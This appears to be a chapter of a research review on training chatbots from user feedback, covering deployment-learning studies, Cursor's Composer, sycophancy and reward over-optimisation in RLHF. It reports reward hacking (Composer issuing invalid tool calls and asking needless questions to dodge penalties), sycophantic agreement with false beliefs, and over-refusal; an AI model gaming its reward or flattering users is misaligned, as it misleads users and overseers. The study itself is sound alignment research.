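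*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk chatbot that collected its own training examples. A classifier estimated from each user message whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored the message as an example to imitate. Otherwise, it wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later learned to predict the user's answer.

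The classifier's results show why user reactions are useful. With 1,000 training examples, it scored 0.84 out of 1 at spotting dissatisfied users. A method based on the chatbot's uncertainty about its reply scored only 0.56, since chatbots often give wrong replies with high confidence.

The researchers used a test that was independent of the feedback, in which the chatbot had to pick the real next line of a conversation between two people from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 lines of human conversation, it got 30.3% right. This rose to 39.7% when the team added 60,000 messages from satisfied users and 60,000 answers to the "Oops!" question, all from the chatbot's own chats. When the chatbot had already trained on 131,000 human lines, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. About 20,000 "Oops!" answers helped as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because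 each answer responded to an actual mistake.

Learning from its own replies reduced the chatbot's accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when the team kept only the replies that users seemed to like. However, all these results come from a simple system that chose its replies from a stock of ready-made lines, and the users were paid workers.

BlenderBot 3 was closer to a modern chatbot. Users could give each of its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons, such as off topic, incorrect or rude. Meta planned to retrain the model on this feedback in large batches.

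Before the launch, the team compared several kinds of feedback in conversations with paid workers. The workers rated 49.3% of the replies from an older chatbot, SeeKeR, as good. That share was 51.3% after training on written comments, 55.5% with the best method of using good-or-bad ratings, and 56.7% with feedback about which step had gone wrong, such as a badly chosen web search. Combining feedback about steps with the ratings gave 59.1%. Workers provided both the feedback and the final ratings, so the result shows that they preferred the new replies but is weaker evidence that the replies were more accurate.

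The public's feedback was messier. Paid workers rated 89.7% of the replies users had liked as good, but also 53.2% of those users had marked as nonsensical. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of learning from this data on a small version of the chatbot. They scored the results with their reward model and by how much the chatbot's words overlapped with replies written by lab members.

| Feedback added to training | Reward model's score | Overlap with expert replies |
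|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Users' thumbs as given | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Thumbs predicted by a model that learned from users | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Thumbs predicted by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The reward model's scores in the last two rows are weak evidence, because that model also supplied the training signal. Overlap with expert replies is a cruder measure, since a good reply may use different words, but it is independent of users' thumbs ratings. By that measure, training directly on the thumbs ratings made the chatbot worse, even though the reward model's score rose. The chatbot improved slightly when it was instead trained on ratings predicted for every reply by a model that had learned from the same thumbs ratings. These predictions even out odd ratings and fill in missing ones.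 Training with the main reward model improved the chatbot more, but that model had also learned from about 23,000 ratings by paid workers.

Meta used this last method on the full-sized chatbot and called the result BlenderBot 3x. The team also discarded praise from users who had tried to provoke unsafe replies. Paid workers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, against 85.3% for the old one. On the website, the share of replies that got a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share that got a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Paid workers and website users had both contributed to the training signal, so neither group was a fully independent judge, but it is reassuring that they agreed.

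Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small version's share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training on labels from the main reward model. Xu and colleagues had to teach it separately when to change the subject, which raised that share above 99%.

### Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

Few people click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so researchers have recently looked for feedback in what users type next. Two of these projects use WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

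In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT‑4 to look for signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 of these conversations, and found them in about 13%. GPT‑4 then summarised what each user seemed to want and wrote an answer to match. The researchers paired each new answer with the one the user had complained about, which gave them 20,281 training pairs. They also built smaller sets in which the model they were training wrote both answers.

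Training on the GPT‑4 pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small model from Microsoft, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard. Both tests use a model to compare answers to a fixed set of requests. The judge in both was a version of GPT‑4, which had also found the complaints and written the preferred answers, so it was not independent.

A control experiment suggests that users contributed little to these gains. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on answers that GPT‑4 had written and ranked without user feedback, and it scored 32.5% and 30.5% on the two tests. Training with user feedback raised each score by only about two percentage points more, and even this may be due to differences between the two sets of training questions. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 when the GPT‑4 data was based on user feedback than with the control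 data. It did better with user feedback when it wrote its own training answers.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, provide more independent evidence. They trained a reward model directly on users' reactions. Since most reactions concern a single answer and don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the researchers had a model sort them into four grades, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. The reward model learns to estimate the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is

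$$R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 \mid x) + P(y > 2 \mid x) + P(y > 3 \mid x)$$

where *x* is the conversation including the answer, and *y* is the grade. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7, which is the average grade the model expects the answer to get.

In a sample of follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The full collection still yielded 186,000 usable examples. Reward models did consistently better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many people.

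Peng and colleagues then used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 20,000 new prompts. Its average score over six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when it was trained with a conventional reward model. The biggest gains were on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which also use a model as the judge. But the score also rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with fixed answers, where taste doesn't affect the marking. The GSM8K gain is good evidence that training on ordinary reactions can improve accuracy, although some of the benefit may have come from the model that graded the reactions.

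Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected the feedback in 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the reward model preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of cases, down from 90.4%. However, the corrections also made the reward model more likely to favour refusing harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues at Cornell University had the clearest measure of success. In their game, a paid player saw ten abstract shapes and described three to five of them, and a model had to select exactly those within 20 turns. Between rounds, the original version of the model judged from the conversations which selections players had responded well to, and the researchers retrained the current version on those. Over six rounds, the retrained model's success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

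The researchers measured success by comparing the selected shapes with the targets, and they never trained the model on that result. They also tested the first version again in the last round to see whether players had simply become better at describing shapes. It won 33% of its games, so nearly all the improvement came from training.

The versions that learned from both approval and complaints did worse than those that learned only from approval. One version that learned from both began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers reason that a complaint rules out one selection but leaves a huge number of others possible.

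### Composer's gains and loopholes

Cursor uses the same idea in a product that programmers rely on for work. The company first tried it on Tab, its autocomplete feature, and described its use on Composer in March 2026. Each training cycle draws on billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people using the current version. Before Jackson and colleagues release a new version, they run it through tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse.

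Because a cycle takes only about five hours, the feedback is nearly always about the version being trained. Feedback on an older version would make training harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measure the kind of reaction that Composer's training rewards, so they are not an independent check. They do show that the training modestly shifted real users' behaviour in the intended direction.

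Training also produced two cases of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in it without doing the task better.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor's system discarded any example with an invalid call, so these calls could never earn a negative reward. Training made other failures less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so they could become more common by comparison. Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

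The second loophole was that Composer could not lose points for code it didn't write, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This was harder to spot than the first loophole because a good programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear. But the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

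The company argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Users have work to finish and will object when the model cheats, so each attempt serves as a bug report.

A program that passes a benchmark's tests by a trick will soon annoy someone who needs it to work, but that annoyance changes the model only if it affects the reward. This didn't happen with either of Composer's loopholes. The system discarded the broken calls along with any complaints about them, and the reward didn't penalize needless questions. The engineers caught the second problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, which wasn't part of the reward. Meta had a similar problem when it rewarded a chatbot for heart reactions.

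Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition". That is true, but the condition fails wherever the reward has a loophole. Users can also be satisfied with something that will harm them. Code with a hidden security hole, for example, may stay in a project for years and count as a success the whole time, though a test for such holes could find it in minutes.

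### What the successes have in common

Feedback works best when users can check the result. Players in the Cornell game could see which shapes the model had picked, and programmers can find out whether their code runs. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested small models that retrained every night on the reactions of simulated users. Learning from users kept working only when users could see the outcome and the system excluded failed attempts from the training data. When users couldn't see whether the model had done its job, 80% of its training examples were failures that users had thanked it for.

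The evidence that feedback has to be recent is weaker. Hancock and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points by retraining their chatbot halfway through collecting corrections, so that the second half addressed its newer mistakes. Peng and colleagues improved Llama with old reactions to answers that other models had written. Having new answers to score mattered more in their experiment. When the reward model scored answers that Llama had written before training began, the average rose only from 58.1% to 58.6%, and the larger gain came from scoring new answers during training. Cursor now gets most reactions within an hour and expects to wait longer as Composer takes on bigger tasks, but users will then be judging finished work.

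Most teams also filtered or corrected the feedback, and positive feedback needs this as much as negative feedback does. Liu and colleagues found that in one collection, many of the prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it. Shi and colleagues told their models to keep the preferred answers safe, but warn that this isn't foolproof.

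Finally, a developer needs a separate test before release, because users' feedback covers only the tasks they bring. Chen and colleagues think their model probably got worse at everything except the game. The players couldn't have noticed, since they only asked it about shapes.

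## How much do users' reactions reveal about whether an answer was right?

A thumbs-up is evidence that an answer was right only if users give it to right answers more often than to wrong ones. The same test applies to complaints and to silence. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users complain about 20 of the wrong answers, and about 20 of the right ones because they dislike the tone or misunderstood the answer. Half of the complaints are about wrong answers, so a complaint raises the chance that an answer was wrong from 10% to 50%. But 80 of the 960 answers that drew no complaint are also wrong, so silence lowers that chance only slightly, from 10% to 8.3%.

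These numbers are invented, but research on real conversations also suggests that complaints are useful evidence about whether an answer was right, while silence isn't. A harder problem is that users react to how confident an answer sounds, how long it is and whether it agrees with them, which can make a wrong answer look right.

### Most failures draw no complaint

Few users press the feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. The heart reactions that Meta once used to train a chatbot were even rarer, at about 0.1%.

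Users react more often in what they type. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the sentiment of the developers' messages. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, since satisfied users often just leave. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Their figure is high partly because they count any rephrased request or request for missing detail as negative feedback, even though someone who asks for a label on a chart's vertical axis may be happy with the chart.

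The balance of positive and negative feedback can also depend on how users give it. Typed reactions are mostly negative, but visitors to the BlenderBot 3 website pressed thumbs-up more often than thumbs-down. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, reports that people who train learning systems tend to give far more praise than criticism. A company therefore can't treat the share of positive reactions as the share of right answers.

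Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that users don't report. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from WildChat. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing a failure, such as a factual error or an answer that missed what the user wanted. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible failures, and the rest were mixed. Some users thank a chatbot that has failed them, as Kongsilp's simulated users did, but the most common pattern was to stop replying.

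The 79% figure probably overstates how often users let a failure pass. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain later. Among the longer conversations, the share of failures that drew no visible reaction from the user falls to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT‑5.4, answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which suggests real progress. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but that means little. No user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them.

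Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. In creative writing, the typical failure was an answer that served a different purpose than the user intended, and neither the user nor the chatbot mentioned the mismatch.

### Who presses the button

The few users who react are not a random sample, because they choose whether to rate and which conversations to rate. Some want responses the model shouldn't give, as did the users in Liu and colleagues' data who praised a model for breaking its safety rules.

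Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, such as those where the chatbot agrees that strangers are conspiring against the user. In a separate sample of unrated conversations, the chatbot endorsed what the user already believed more often than it made something up.

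Conversations with this potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when the user appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on judgments that weren't their own, and many of these users expressed regret. People can penalise a bad outcome once they recognise it, but someone who believes something false usually doesn't know it's false.

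This evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical answer. The raters may also have changed over time. The share of troubling conversations in the rated sample rose during 2025. One explanation in *Who's in Charge?* is that better models made fewer plain errors for people to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample. Ratings can therefore shift from month to month even if the chatbot treats each user the same way.

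Using a model to read typed reactions adds further errors. GPT‑4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, and 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback. Nam and colleagues' method matched human labels 75% of the time, and they had to correct for pasted error messages, which the model mistook for user anger. Newer models are probably better at this, but they still can't detect reactions that users don't write down.

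### Confident, long and well referenced

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much ten kinds of error lower a text's overall rating. One group of paid annotators scored 900 texts, mostly written by models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A separate group checked the same texts for each kind of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores by far the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material had much smaller effects.

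Annotators agreed less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it was a refusal (0.94). Finding a factual error takes more work than recognizing a refusal.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the annotators. The researchers also checked 300 examples carefully themselves. Annotators missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Annotators also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although they contained fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. Some of that may be because good answers sound more confident, but the experiment shows that tone alone can make annotators miss mistakes.

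These were 2023 models and paid annotators, but users of newer systems make similar errors. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes between chatbots that search the web and cite sources. Citations that supported the chatbot's claims made an answer more likely to win, with an estimated effect of 0.29. Irrelevant citations had almost the same effect, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect, though they ought to count heavily against an answer.

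Some users are more discerning. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims, and length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed Search Arena's users. People with scientific questions are probably more used to checking references. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges marked down research answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot that mismatch without opening a source, but they have to read the cited work to see that a citation is irrelevant. Longer answers still won more often.

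Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lower ratings a lot, but refusals are too rare to account for most of the negative feedback in Liu and colleagues' data. They made up less than 3% of the answers in those samples and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Refusals may anger the people who get them, but negative feedback more often follows an answer that didn't do what the user wanted.

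### Pleasant falsehoods

The best-known evidence that people reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT‑4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer was chosen. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

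The researchers then built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user states a false belief and asks for a comment. They paired an agreeable reply with a truthful one. The agreeable reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a reward model. The truthful reply either just corrected the user or also explained the mistake.

The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above one that corrected it without explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

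The 95% figure applies only to a 2023 reward model choosing between a polished falsehood and a truthful answer that gave no reasons. The crowdworkers' results are more relevant to deployed chatbots, since the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up and many users don't. But Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers to be more reliable because they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves. Users who do hold them may well do worse, though this experiment didn't test such users.

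AI judges can also be less reliable on errors they need help to fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a revision that fixed a planted error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72% when it had needed feedback. A company that replaces its human raters with a model may therefore get less reliable judgments on the questions where its chatbot most needs help.

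### Why more ratings don't always help

Some of these faults are random noise, such as misclicks, which largely cancel out over millions of ratings. Others are biases that push many people the same way, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

Suppose users choose between a correct answer and a wrong one that agrees with them. One user in five knows the facts and picks the correct answer. The others can't tell which is correct. If they choose at random, the correct answer gets the 20% who know plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% of the votes. If they choose the agreeable answer 70% of the time, the correct one gets 20% plus 30% of the 80%, or only 44%.

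| Number of votes | Chance that the correct answer wins if unsure users guess | Chance that it wins if unsure users lean towards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 11% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With guessing, a thousand votes almost guarantee the right result, but with the lean they almost guarantee the wrong one, and the company will be more confident in it than it was with 25 votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on enough of these leaning votes would score the wrong answer about 0.24 higher than the correct one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the general case mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and also conclude that a systematic lean among raters carries over into the reward.

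In this example, the agreeable answer wins once unsure users choose it more than 62.5% of the time. If they favor it less strongly, the correct answer still wins, but by less than it should. A larger share of users who can check the answer would help. If two users in five knew the facts, the correct answer would get 58% of the votes, even if unsure users favored the agreeable one as strongly as in the example.

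Real feedback contains both errors peculiar to individuals and errors that many people share. Peng and colleagues' reward models improved when the same amount of feedback came from more people, as we'd expect if many errors are individual. But the annotators in Hosking and colleagues' experiment who trusted assertive answers shared a bias, and hiring more annotators like them wouldn't have removed it.

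Some disagreement comes from people wanting different things, rather than from noise or bias. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint in their real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of them that way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is accurate, but a chatbot that learned from it to give everyone vegan recipes would get worse for most people.

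Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a noisy learning signal. When they simply trained Vicuna, a small 2023 model, towards answers that users had liked and away from those they hadn't, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of conversations and to 24.3 with another. The same method improved Mistral, another small model, slightly with one set and a lot with the other. Their results don't show how much of the problem is noise and how much is bias, which matters because a larger dataset would help only with the noise.

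### How much do people favour agreement now?

A chatbot is sometimes right to agree, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated justified from unjustified agreement in three large collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains the choices of annotators in five countries.

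A model graded how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. The researchers checked a sample of 299 gradings, and the model's grade matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user's claim than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

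| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when it was justified. In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter because people generally like flattery.

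Chatbot Arena is the most important exception because its voters are the closest of the three groups to ordinary users. They showed the strongest preference for agreement when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, such as blaming someone else for a quarrel the user had caused. Their preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

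Users may be worse judges of their own conduct than outsiders are, but the three groups also saw different questions, and answers from different models. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer may sometimes have come from the better model. Some of these categories may contain little more than a hundred comparisons, so the small negative figure for Community Alignment could be chance.

A chatbot's flattery can also have causes other than biased feedback. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user directly before the question increased unjustified agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any change to the weights. They also trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters. The model agreed unjustifiably about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when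 the instructions played those values down.

### When to trust the user, and when the annotator

Users are better judges than annotators of whether an answer met their needs, because an annotator has to guess what the user wanted and may prefer a polished answer to the wrong question. Users are also better judges when using the answer shows whether it works, as with code or a spreadsheet formula.

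A good annotator is more reliable than a user at judging facts that take research to verify, medical and legal advice, whether a source supports a claim, and whether a chatbot was right to refuse a dangerous request. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together is asking because they don't know, so their satisfaction with the answer is poor evidence that it's correct. A pharmacist with time to look it up can determine whether the answer is right.

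But paid judges can be wrong too, as were the annotators who trusted confident answers and the crowdworkers who sometimes preferred persuasive falsehoods. Guidelines may not help much if they're vague. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers behind one influential set of training data had to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They also cite an experiment in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Without knowledge of the subject, access to sources and enough time to use them, annotators can't check facts much better than users can, and they know less about what the user wanted.

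Personal advice is the hardest kind of answer to judge. Someone who asks whether to leave their partner knows far more about the relationship than any annotator, but also has strong reasons to prefer one answer. An annotator can notice that the chatbot condemned the partner after hearing only one side, but can't know whether the advice was good. The user may find out months later, when their thumbs-up is already in the data, and *Who's in Charge?* notes that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

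## How can training turn a small bias in feedback into a large change in behaviour?

In most collections of human choices, people prefer agreeable answers only slightly. RLHF can turn that slight preference into habitual flattery, because it converts the choices into scores and trains the chatbot towards whatever scores highest. A chatbot that simply copied the choices would flatter its users only a little too often.

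### How a narrow lead grows

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus *β* times the divergence from the starting model. For any prompt *x*, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by exp(*r*/*β*). Dividing by *Z*(*x*) then makes the results add up to 1. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small difference in reward can change the probabilities a lot when *β* is small.

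Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 70% of the time and an agreeable wrong one 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong one 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that people prefer the wrong answer about 55% of the time. With *β* = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises from 30% to 76%. With *β* = 0.05, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the share rises to 96%.

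With only two answers, the solution is easy to derive. Let *p₀* be the wrong answer's starting share, *p* its share after training and Δ its lead in reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

The bias moves the logarithm of the odds by Δ/*β*, so halving *β* has the same effect as doubling the bias. The table uses a lead of 0.2 throughout.

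| *β* | Share after training if the wrong answer starts at 30% | Share if it starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 53% |

Real training moves a chatbot towards this solution, but the chatbot may never reach it, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and developers usually stop training before it has fully converged.

### When one reward outvotes another

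Developers usually combine several rewards, so a bias in one of them may not matter. Suppose one signal scores the correct answer 0.2 higher than the agreeable one, while user ratings score the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings carry a share *w* of the weight, the agreeable answer's lead in the combined reward is 0.5*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*), which is positive once *w* is more than 2/7, or about 29%.

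| Weight on user ratings | Agreeable answer's lead in the combined reward | Its share after training (from 30%, *β* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.06 | 11% |
| 30% | +0.01 | 34% |
| 40% | +0.08 | 68% |
| 50% | +0.15 | 90% |

Training makes the chatbot more accurate when user ratings carry 20% of the weight, but wrong most of the time when they carry 40%. A new signal, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added in April 2025, can therefore change a chatbot's behaviour even if it carries less than half the weight.

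### The condition for more sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the two-answer result. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Let *m₁* be the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over the answers that agree and *m₀* the average over those that correct the user. (Their paper uses *β* for what is 1/*β* here.) Training changes the probability of agreement by

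$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the first example, *p* is 0.3, *m₁* is 7.39, *m₀* is 1 and *Z* is 2.92, so sycophancy rises by 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%. Sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*.

When the push for reward is weak, training favours agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When the push is strong, a few answers with unusually high rewards can determine which kind training favours. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections get 0 and the remaining 1% get 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.03 for correction, and with a weak push (*β* = 1) training favours agreement. With a stronger push (*β* = 0.2), training favours correction because the rare corrections with a reward of 3 outweigh all the other answers.

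Extreme rewards can also do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, two that start at 49% each and one that starts at 2%. The rare answer is the least acceptable, but a superficial feature gives it the highest reward. Before training, the reward looks sound because it ranks the two common answers correctly, yet strong optimisation shifts probability to the rare one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar problem in a training run. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the chatbot exploited this until training collapsed.

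Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to people's choices. They show that a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that agreeing answers get the higher average reward, because strong preferences affect the average more than mild ones. For example, suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than the correction's. The result assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce people's choices. If it can't, the bias in those choices is certain to carry over to the reward only if it is larger than the reward model's error.

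The researchers tested how often the condition holds in three public reward models, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, a chatbot wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Part of this gap may come from style, because the chatbot wrote the two sets under different instructions and the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging.

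The team then had another chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result is partly built into the method, because the same reward model both sorted the questions and picked the answers. Still, it shows that a single round of optimisation can make a chatbot more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

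The correction they propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the wrong answer's lead and keeps that answer at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the changes that stop sycophancy from rising, this penalty keeps the chatbot closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They haven't tested it in training. Using it would require a detector that identifies both a false belief and agreement with it, even when the user only implies the belief, and the chatbot might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

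They also conjecture that rewards will favour sycophancy more when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They don't test this either, but if it's true, user feedback is riskier than annotator feedback because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and their votes give the conjecture only mixed support. These voters strongly favoured agreement when they had made an invalid moral claim, but only weakly overall.

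### Pushing a score too far

Sycophancy is one case of over-optimisation, in which optimising too hard for a stand-in for quality eventually stops improving real quality or makes it worse. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, who used models from the GPT‑3 series. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

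True quality rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where *a* reflects how fast quality improves at first and *b* how quickly errors in the score eat into the gain. The first formula is for choosing the best-scoring of *n* answers and the second for reinforcement learning, and each has its own values of *a* and *b*. In the first, quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The team fitted this formula on up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

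Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot gained less from the training than a small one but over-optimised about as much. Penalising divergence had a similar effect to stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence. In the two-answer example, raising the probability of the wrong answer from 30% to 96% produces a divergence of about 1, roughly the same as picking the best of six answers.

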